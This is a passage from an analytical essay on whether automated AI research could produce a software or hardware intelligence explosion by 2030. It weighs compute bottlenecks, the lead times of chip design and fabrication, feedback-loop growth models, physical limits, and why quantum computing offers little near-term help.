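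### Whether smaller experiments are enough

The two versions disagree about whether research needs experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Davidson thinks it doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many networks of a given ability on the same chips. The number of experiments it can run then grows along with its AI labour, so the argument for a maximum speed no longer applies, because it depends on one of them staying fixed.

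A sceptic can answer that more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of the experiments that matter most. If each of those experiments takes 1% of the company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become.

Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has been falling for a decade. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, that number halves every year.

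This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero for frontier-sized experiments, but it is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because the compute available for experiments was growing throughout. Josephson (2025) makes this objection in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. A trial on several hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and it may be just large enough to show which ideas will work at full scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get larger trials each year.

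Davidson also expects abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment. The AIs could design trials more carefully, stop failing ones early and remove wasted computation from the code. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they address the effect of researchers' skill, which the factory estimates leave out.

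The best reply is that efficiency gains of this kind run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity. Even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Once every experiment uses as little computing power as possible, the next good idea will still be harder to find than the last and will take more experiments to confirm.

He also argues that the elasticities for factories are measured over too short a period. Elasticities tend to be higher in the long run because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks. In the extreme case, he notes, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experimental compute. But the AI systems themselves run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more of them than running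 the experiment. The less extreme version is reasonable, though a new way of doing research may itself need testing.

Davidson relies most on judgement when he rejects low maximum speeds. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would improve algorithms less than ten times as fast as people do today, and he has doubts about any figure below 30 times. That leads him to elasticities between 0.83 and 1. His opinion is informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, but he concedes that a sceptic can accept a lower maximum.

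He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithms now improve 2.5-fold a year, that is over twelve years of algorithmic progress in one, so research would have to average more than twelve times its present speed. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.83, the company would need nearly 3,000 times as much research labour to reach that speed. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, no amount of labour would be enough. The upper half of his range therefore looks high to me for such a demanding definition, unless algorithms are already improving much faster than 2.5-fold a year. At the highest published estimate, tenfold a year, research would only have to average five times its present speed.

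### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even if automated researchers could find better algorithms without more compute, they might need more compute to benefit from them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes nearly all past efficiency gains to changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage together. Another was a better way to divide training compute between a larger network and more text, known as Chinchilla.

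A model's error falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. An ordinary improvement in algorithms has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed amount. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scale-dependent improvements, which raise the exponent and so help more in larger runs. If a new method is equivalent to 1.5 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in size, the method is equivalent to 96 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A leading company would therefore measure a huge gain from an algorithm that gave a university group only a modest one.

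Much of what forecasters count as software progress may therefore have come from building larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress by making improvements harder to discover and to use.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 as A rises from 10 to 100. Capability would then stay at 10,000 until the company found more compute, even if automated researchers raised A to a million. If the company then doubled T to 200, capability would jump to 40,000, because the algorithms to use the extra compute would already exist.

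In a world like this, a software explosion on fixed hardware stalls however good the researchers are. A company could delay the stall by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. If those runs use a tenth of its research compute, it could make them up to ten times larger, but only once, and the full tenfold increase would leave no compute for testing ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such algorithms. Nobody had much reason to look for algorithms that need more compute than anyone could buy, and nobody could have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would work on making small runs more productive, as university groups already do to some extent.

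The results from university groups are also a reason for doubt. These groups have been short of compute for years and had a strong incentive to find such methods, yet the changes that help at every scale account for only a factor of about 2.6. A million automated researchers might find methods that a few thousand academics missed, but there is little evidence so far of how much there is to find.

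Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the scale question on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They measured how much extra compute the network would have needed to predict text equally well without each improvement. Three techniques that they classed as useful at any scale were together worth about 3.5 times the compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and is common in large models, brought no gain in training at this size. They estimated from the research literature that the transformer is worth 10 to 50 times the compute in large models. Josephson suggests that advances of this kind account for perhaps 99% of all the gains so far.

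That 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the scale-dependent advances they found were the transformer and its derivatives. They also left out reasoning and other methods that developers apply after initial training, which have brought much of the recent progress. An improvement that helps at large scale can also be discovered at a smaller one. Google's researchers, for example, trained the larger of the original transformers in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

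The evidence from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is mixed. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's engineers evidently made up for much missing hardware with better algorithms. But Josephson notes that the most valuable of those algorithms also work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is far more than a university could afford.

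### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill think more modelling of the existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute matters less. Researchers could also measure how much progress has come from better algorithms and how much from better training data, since a software explosion may be less likely if most of it has come from data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an idea at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can pay for.

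Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could run a cheaper test by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run but hard to learn from. With equal weights, doubling only the number of researchers speeds up research 1.33-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.40-fold if it is 0.83 and 1.41-fold if it is 1, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish these. With a thousand times the labour, the speedups are 2-fold, 10-fold and 32-fold, which a fairly crude experiment could tell apart. A company couldn't hire a thousand times as many people for a test, but it could run a thousand times as many AI agents on a small problem.

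METR's NanoGPT test came closest to this. Its budget covered both the agents' experiments and the cost of running the agents, so extra spending could have bought more of either. The agents' progress soon stalled, seemingly because they ran out of good ideas rather than computing power.

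## Whether AI could speed up the making of hardware

If automated researchers run short of chips, they might help design and build more. Premise 5 of the hardware argument is that this would take too long to matter by 2030, because most of the work happens in factories and on building sites, where faster thinking helps less.

### Two loops through hardware

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways for AI to improve its own hardware. One is the chip technology loop, in which AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Factories then make better chips, AI companies use them to train and run more capable AI, and that AI does the next round of chip research.

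In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. This produces more chips rather than better ones. The extra chips run more capable AI, which designs better robots, and those robots build factories faster.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Time for one round | Chance that it accelerates alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
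| Software | AI research | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | All work of building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | 80% |

The last column shows Forethought's very rough odds that progress would speed up once AI did all the work in a loop, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Forethought puts the chance at 75% for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at 90% for all three loops combined.

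The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, and AI will probably automate them last. Chip researchers learn much of their craft from one another in person, which leaves little data for training an AI, and they need physical experiments to test their ideas. The production loop also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

### From a design to an installed chip

Engineers decide what a chip should do and write its logic in a kind of programming language. They verify the logic in simulation, lay out the transistors and wires, and send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory builds up the circuits on a silicon wafer in many hundreds of steps. Other plants cut up the wafer, package the chips with their memory and test them.

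| Stage | Typical time | What mostly sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and verification | 18 to 24 months, often longer | Thinking and simulation |
| First chips | 4 to 6 months | Physical processing |
| Testing and correction | Several months | Measurement, and another pass through the factory if there is a serious error |
| Volume production | 4 to 6 months per batch | Physical processing |
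| Installation | 3 to 6 months | Transport, construction and electricity |

The design time comes from Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* and the installation time from Epoch AI. The other figures are rough norms for advanced chips. The later stages overlap somewhat, but getting from tape-out to large numbers of working chips in data centres usually takes at least a year.

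Jalapeño, a recent chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for running language models, was designed unusually fast. OpenAI says it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie, Nanos and their co-authors (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs to examine the chip, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out. That would put tape-out in late 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that deployment will begin in late 2026. So even with this fast design, the first chips would come into use about a year after the design was finished.

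Suppose a normal chip takes 21 months to design and another 12 to make and install. If AI cut the design time to zero, the whole cycle would shrink from 33 months to 12, making it 2.75 times as fast. More intelligence at the design stage could not speed it up further. More generally, in the economist Benjamin Jones's model of AI and research (Jones 2025), the gain depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks slow the overall process.

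### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known AI system for chip design. It does floorplanning, which means deciding where to place the large blocks of a chip. Good placement shortens the wires, which can make a chip faster and reduce its power use. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns from many attempts. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers.

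Google has used AlphaChip in its products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. They also describe a blind test inside Google in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports outside tests in which human experts and simulated annealing produced better results than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the tests. They said the critics had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips first, which is its main advantage, and had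 used too little computing power, stopped the training early and chosen designs for outdated factories.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many parallel jobs, longer training and designs for a newer manufacturing process. Annealing and the human experts still did better. In repeated runs on one processor design, layouts made by annealing needed 11% less wire on average than those from AlphaChip trained from scratch, though power use was almost identical. As of November 2025, the group knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone else.

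Google had little reason to put inferior layouts into chips it spends billions on, so AlphaChip probably does help its engineers. But the licences for commercial chip-design software prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders can't check the blind test, and the public evidence favours the older method. The dispute matters little for an intelligence explosion, because floorplanning is only one step in chip design and a perfect floorplan would not shorten the year after tape-out.

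### Better circuits and faster designs

AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, uses language models to propose changes to a program or circuit and automatic tests to select the best ones. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on the chip) 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, because the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time.

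Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs. The next generation of TPUs includes one of its circuits, which the company calls counterintuitive but efficient. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a cache should keep, while an earlier human effort took months.

OpenAI has given more detailed figures for Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that AI-assisted work improved on human designs by 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a 4-bit multiply-and-add circuit, and 10% for a 32-bit adder. The area of the chip's matrix units, which contain many such circuits, fell by 10%. If these units occupied 39% of the chip, as arithmetic does on Google's TPU v2, the saving would free about 4% of its area, so the improvement to the whole would be much smaller than the largest improvement to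 a component, as with the Gemini kernel.

Other projects in 2026 aimed to automate the entire design. The startup Verkor.io gave its AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. According to Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, the result would barely keep up with a cheap Intel processor from 2011, and nobody had manufactured it.

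Architect Labs went further with Redwood, a small AI accelerator. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its system then designed and verified the logic and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. When the engineers changed the specification, a new version was ready within 48 hours. Redwood has not yet been manufactured and runs only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another. The Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens per second on a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would reach 49 tokens per second and do 3.4 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chip.

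The company also ran a small language model on Redwood and used the model to look for improvements to its own operations. The model found several, so the loop exists on a small scale, but people set up the experiment and chose what to improve.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie says she hopes to design a chip in a week instead of six months to two years. Each chip would still take months to manufacture, but faster design could let companies afford specialised chips for many more purposes, including particular AI models. That could be its most valuable result, because specialisation has driven much of the recent progress in AI chips.

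### Building a new factory

A leading-edge chip factory usually takes two to three years from the start of construction to first production. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. The company has to build a huge clean room with its own supplies of ultrapure water, gases and electricity, install the machines, and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

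The most advanced chip factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Each has over 100,000 parts and takes more than a year to build, and ASML delivered 44 in 2024. To make many more, ASML would need its suppliers to expand too, including the makers of its mirrors and lasers. Developing a new kind of machine takes much longer than building an existing one. ASML delivered its first extreme-ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not begin using the technology in volume until about 2019.

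AI could shorten planning, help with permit applications, and find the causes of defects sooner. Robots that work day and night could speed up construction, but someone would have to build them first. But concrete would still need time to harden, and each wafer would have to go through hundreds of steps in order.

Existing factories offer quicker gains. If AI helped engineers raise the share of a production line's chips that work from 80% to 100%, the line would produce a quarter more working chips without any new machines. A factory could make this gain only once.

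The hardware loops could do little by 2030. If AI took over all chip design in January 2028 and needed only a month for each design, its first chips would reach data centres in early 2029, and chips designed with their help would follow in spring 2030. A factory begun in January 2028 would start production in 2030 or 2031.

Suppose the first new design performs twice as well as the chip it replaces and every factory switches to it at once. If the world's stock of computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold over the next year, chips made that year would have supplied 60% of the total at the end of it. Doubling their performance makes the total 1.6 times as large as it would have been. That increase is smaller than the industry's normal annual growth, and the measured gains from AI-assisted design are far smaller than a factor of two.

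### The growing research effort behind Moore's law

Sceptics can also point out that improving chips has taken ever more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. On this view, even a large supply of automated researchers might only maintain the old pace of progress.

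The same figures support the opposite conclusion once the number of researchers can grow with the number and quality of the chips. Over roughly 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only 4.2 doublings, so the return to research was

21 ÷ 4.2 = 5 doublings of density per doubling of effort.

Forethought uses a similar figure, about five doublings of computing performance per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. At a return of 5, far above the threshold of 1, each doubling would take only 57% as long as the one before. Better chips required many more researchers, but the chips improved so much that AI researchers running on them could easily have supplied the extra effort.

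However, the historical effort included equipment and physical experiments as well as thinking, and AI labour would multiply only the thinking. If thinking accounted for a third of the effect, the return to AI labour alone would be about 1.7. If it accounted for less than a fifth, the return would be below 1 and the loop would slow down. Forethought expects the return to be above 1, which seems reasonable but is hard to verify, because the industry has never had cheap, plentiful researchers working with a fixed number of laboratories.

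Dettmers's claim that a superintelligence could not speed up the development of memory chips is strongest where physical trials limit the speed of development. New generations of high-bandwidth memory have appeared roughly every two years. Automated researchers could choose better trials and learn more from each one, but they would still wait months for a test wafer. They could run more trials at once only if the manufacturer diverted production lines from customer orders, which would be expensive during a shortage.

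His claim is therefore too strong, though he is probably right that AI will not transform memory by 2030. Chip designers can also work around slow memory. Redwood, for instance, keeps data next to its arithmetic units and passes results from one part of the chip to the next, which reduces traffic to shared memory.

### Loops that reinforce one another

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress alone may do so when combined with another. Suppose software and chip technology each have a return of 0.6. If researchers' output doubles, software and chips each become 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as efficient. Either gain alone would less than double the number of AI researchers. Together they multiply it by 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2.3, so progress accelerates. In this simplified case, that happens if and only if the returns add up to more than 1.

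*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, applies the same idea to the whole economy. It includes both the feedback loop through economic output and the help that research in one sector gives to research in others. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning that output reaches infinity at a finite date, if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

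*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer summary of the results by Davidson, Halperin and two other economists, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has had unusually high returns. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

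These thresholds are low partly because the model has an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, which rules out the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's model. The economists argue that explosive growth is still possible with such a bottleneck if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also acknowledge that an economy just above the threshold might take decades to explode. They include physical limits on building compute among the factors that will determine how fast it happens.

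The simulation gives little support for an explosion by 2030 that depends on hardware. Its six years begin only when AI does all software research, so they would run until 2032 even if that had happened in 2026. The simulation also ignores bottlenecks, and waiting for a factory is one of the most obvious. It is better evidence for an explosion in the 2030s, when there would be time for several rounds of chip design and for new factories to open.

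### How far the loops could run

None of the loops can continue forever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much each loop could add to effective compute before it reached physical limits. They describe their research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, as rough.

| Loop | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 10¹³-fold | Training becomes far more efficient than human learning |
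| Chip technology, conventional chips | About 200-fold | Epoch AI's limit for present technology |
| Chip technology, new kinds of chip | About 10⁶-fold | The Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵-fold | Solar power and a larger share of electricity |
| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹-fold | All the energy the sun emits |

A chip operating at the Landauer limit could erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits with one joule. An 8-bit operation takes in 16 bits and puts out eight, so it erases at least eight. If it erases ten, the chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the 10¹³ that the best chips perform now. But a transistor may need 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy to work reliably, which would reduce the possible improvement to a factor of 30,000 to 300,000.

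The production estimate multiplies the potential growth in AI chips' share of the world's electricity by the potential growth in energy supply. Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Some of the growth in share has already happened, since the chips sold by the end of 2025 would use about 0.6% of the world's electricity if they ran at 70% of full power.

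Even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the limits on chip production are too distant to stop an explosion in the 2030s. Before 2030, the delays matter much more than these limits. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that the software loop will fade early and hardware will then drive progress, slowly at first, at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It also describes a faster scenario, in which software improves at least a millionfold within months and the resulting AI finds quicker ways to build chips and factories. The hardware loops could then start much sooner than today's lead times suggest, but only because a software explosion had already happened on existing chips.

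## Whether quantum computing would bring the date closer

Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing’s Inevitable Role* argues that ordinary (classical) computers will eventually be too limited to sustain runaway progress, and that the singularity "will be at least partially quantum". The second half of premise 5 is that quantum computing will not lift the hardware limits by 2030. That would be wrong only if quantum computers could speed up some of the work that AI research needs and someone built large enough ones in about four years.

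### Qubits and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, such as a single atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, can be in a superposition of both. Physicists describe its state with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Three qubits have eight possible results and therefore eight amplitudes, and n qubits have 2ⁿ.

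Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that 300 qubits could in theory store more information than there are particles in the known universe. That information can't be read out, because measuring 300 qubits gives only 300 ordinary bits and destroys the superposition.

Quantum algorithms get around this with interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel. For example, one standard operation turns a qubit from 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. If a programmer applies it again, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have +½ each, which add up to 1, so a measurement always gives 0.

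A useful quantum algorithm arranges the operations so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem. For the rest, a superposition of every possible answer is useless, because measuring it gives one answer at random.

### Exponential and quadratic speed-ups

The largest known speed-ups are exponential, but they apply to special problems. The best-known example comes from Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of large numbers and would break much of today's encryption. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts this speed-up as a well-founded advantage, because the algorithm provably works and decades of effort have produced no fast classical method. Simulating molecules and materials is another good candidate for an exponential speed-up, since electrons obey quantum mechanics and a classical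 computer can need exponentially more memory to track them.

Grover's search algorithm applies much more widely but gives only a quadratic speed-up. Finding one marked item in an unsorted list of a trillion takes a classical computer 500 billion checks on average. Grover's algorithm takes about 800,000, roughly the square root of a trillion. Similar methods give quadratic speed-ups for many problems in optimisation and statistics.

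Grover's algorithm could not train a neural network by searching for good parameters. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would cut the search to roughly the square root of that number, which is still 2^(800 billion). Ordinary training avoids this search by calculating which direction to adjust the parameters. To improve on it, a quantum computer would have to speed up that calculation or replace it with a better method.

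### Why the operations are slow

Heat, vibration and stray fields easily disturb qubits. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) puts the error rate for two-qubit operations at about 8 in 10,000 on Helios, a 98-qubit machine made by the company Quantinuum. At that rate, a calculation with a million such operations would almost certainly go wrong.

Engineers therefore spread the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures whether neighbouring qubits still agree, without measuring the information itself, and a classical program called a decoder works out which errors to correct. More physical qubits mean more protection but also more things that can fail. If the physical error rate p is below a certain threshold, protection wins:

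logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

Here d is the code distance, roughly the number of physical errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit undetected. If p is a tenth of the threshold, raising d from 3 to 5 makes logical errors ten times rarer, and raising it to 7 makes them ten times rarer again.

Error correction also slows each operation. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated that one error-corrected Toffoli gate, a basic logic operation, would take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine and perhaps 17 milliseconds on a trapped-ion machine. A classical chip does a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), quantum operations are unlikely ever to be faster than classical ones, so a quantum computer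 would have to gain any advantage by needing fewer of them.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a single chip like Nvidia's A100 with a hypothetical quantum computer much better than any that exists today. The hypothetical machine has 10,000 logical qubits, and its operations take 10 microseconds.

| | One A100-class chip | Imagined quantum computer |
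| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| Bits in or out per second | 10 trillion | 1 billion |

An ordinary language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 billion multiplications to produce each token. This machine would take 110 days to do them, while Nvidia's Rubin needs about nine milliseconds. A quantum computer is therefore a very bad replacement for an AI chip unless it can run a different algorithm that takes vastly fewer steps.

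### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Suppose a problem takes N steps on a classical computer that does c steps a second, and √N steps on a quantum computer that needs q seconds for each. The two take equally long when

N ÷ c = √N × q

which gives √N = c × q. The quantum computer needs √N steps of q seconds each, so the break-even time is

c × q² seconds.

The classical computer is faster for any problem that the quantum computer can solve in less than the break-even time. If c is 10¹² and q is 0.001, the break-even time is a million seconds, or about 12 days. If each quantum step is a hundred times slower, so that q is 0.1, the break-even time is ten thousand times longer, at 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years.

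A one-millisecond step is optimistic, because it leaves time for only about six Toffoli gates at 170 microseconds each. Babbush and colleagues thought any interesting step would need at least 100 of them, which would take 17 milliseconds. With c at 10¹², a step that long puts the break-even time at about nine years. They also worked out a real example, a quantum version of simulated annealing, in which each step takes 440 milliseconds. The table shows its break-even times for different speed-ups. A cubic or quartic speed-up means that the number of classical steps is the third or fourth power of the number of quantum steps.

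| Speed-up | Against one processor core | Against a million times that speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The cubic and quartic rows are hypothetical for annealing, though a few other problems have quartic speed-ups. The last column is the relevant one for AI companies because they already divide their work among hundreds of thousands of chips. Dividing a Grover search among many quantum computers helps much less, because a hundred machines finish only about ten times sooner than one.

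Faster error correction would change these numbers a lot. If Toffoli gates became a hundred times faster, a quadratic speedup for annealing would break even with a thousandfold-faster classical computer after 32 days instead of 880 years. Babbush and colleagues thought making the gates even faster would probably take a breakthrough.

Hoefler and colleagues came to the same conclusion about quadratic speed-ups even though they assumed a much faster machine. It would overtake a single specialised classical chip within two weeks only if each step of the search needed no more than a fifth of a 16-bit multiplication, so a step could not include even one full multiplication. They list many current proposals for quantum machine-learning training among the likely dead ends. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a detailed study of a financial calculation, gives less pessimistic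 estimates of the resources needed but also concludes that quadratic speed-ups would not be enough on early machines.

### Loading the data and reading the answer

An exponential speed-up for AI training would overcome even these delays. In 2008, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd presented an algorithm that seemed to make one possible. The algorithm, now called HHL, solves systems of linear equations, which are common in machine learning. A classical computer needs n² steps just to read every coefficient in a system of n equations, but HHL's running time grows only with the logarithm of n. For a billion equations, the base-2 logarithm is about 30.

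The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the catches in a 2015 essay. As Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes it, HHL keeps its exponential advantage only under four conditions:

- The computer can quickly load the known values on one side of the equations into a superposition.
- It can also quickly apply an operation based on the coefficients, which usually requires most of them to be zero.
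- Small changes in the data do not change the solution too much.
- The user does not need the whole solution.

The last condition is especially hard for AI to meet. HHL leaves the solution in the amplitudes of a few dozen qubits, and measuring them gives only a small random sample of what the amplitudes contain. Learning one particular value generally requires running the algorithm about n times. To run a trained neural network on ordinary chips, a company would have to read out all 100 billion of its parameters.

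Loading data is also a problem. The machine imagined by Hoefler and colleagues would need almost three days to load 30 terabytes of training text once. It could not store the text in its 10,000 qubits, so an algorithm that had to consult all of the text a thousand times would spend over seven years loading it. Many proposals instead assume a quantum memory that can supply all the data in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues are optimistic about quantum machine learning, but in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) they accept that the classical processors needed to operate such a memory could often solve the problem themselves.

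### Speed-ups that disappeared

It is hard to compare a quantum algorithm with the best classical one, because the best classical one may not have been discovered yet. Aaronson cites a 2013 quantum algorithm that sorts data into one of two groups, supposedly with an exponential speed-up. If a few values in the data are much larger than the rest, loading the data takes too long. Without such values, a classical program can get nearly the same answer from a random sample, in at most about the square of the number of steps the quantum algorithm takes.

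In 2018, Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, eliminated the exponential advantage of one of the most promising quantum machine-learning algorithms, which recommends products to customers. She did this by giving a classical algorithm a way of sampling the data comparable to what the quantum one assumed. *A setback for quantum machine learning*, a post by the physics blogger dleykam (2021), describes a later paper in which Tang used this approach to show that claimed speed-ups need more careful analysis. Her results affect the machine-learning methods that seemed closest to practical use, but not Shor's algorithm or the simulation of molecules, which rely on a different kind of structure.

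### Training signals that vanish

Another approach avoids HHL and trains a quantum circuit much as developers train a neural network. The circuit has adjustable settings, such as how far each operation rotates a qubit. A classical computer runs the circuit many times, estimates how a small change in each setting would affect the result, and adjusts the settings accordingly.

In large circuits these effects can become too small to detect. Grigoryan (2026), in *Quantum machine learning*, teaches students to recognise such a "barren plateau", where training by gradual adjustment no longer works. If the typical effect halved with every two qubits added, it would be about one part in 34 million at 50 qubits. Each run gives a random result, so detecting an effect that small would take about 10¹⁵ runs, roughly the square of 34 million. IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor can do up to 100,000 runs per second,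 according to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026). At that speed, estimating the effect of a single setting would take about 360 years.

Researchers can design circuits that avoid this problem. But the structure that makes a circuit easy to train often makes it easy to simulate on a classical computer too, and then there is no reason to use a quantum one.

### The machines of late 2026

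Quantum computers have improved quickly, particularly in error correction. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) describes storing one logical qubit on Quantinuum's Helios at code distances of 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance made errors about 12 times rarer, and at distance 7 the rate was about five errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives a rate of 772 per million for comparable tests on Google's Willow chip.

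The best figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be almost twice as high. The distance-7 logical qubit took up 73 of the machine's 98 physical qubits, including those used to check for errors. Operations between two logical qubits, which the team could test only up to distance 5, failed about 70 times per million. All of these operations were of a restricted kind that a classical computer can easily simulate.

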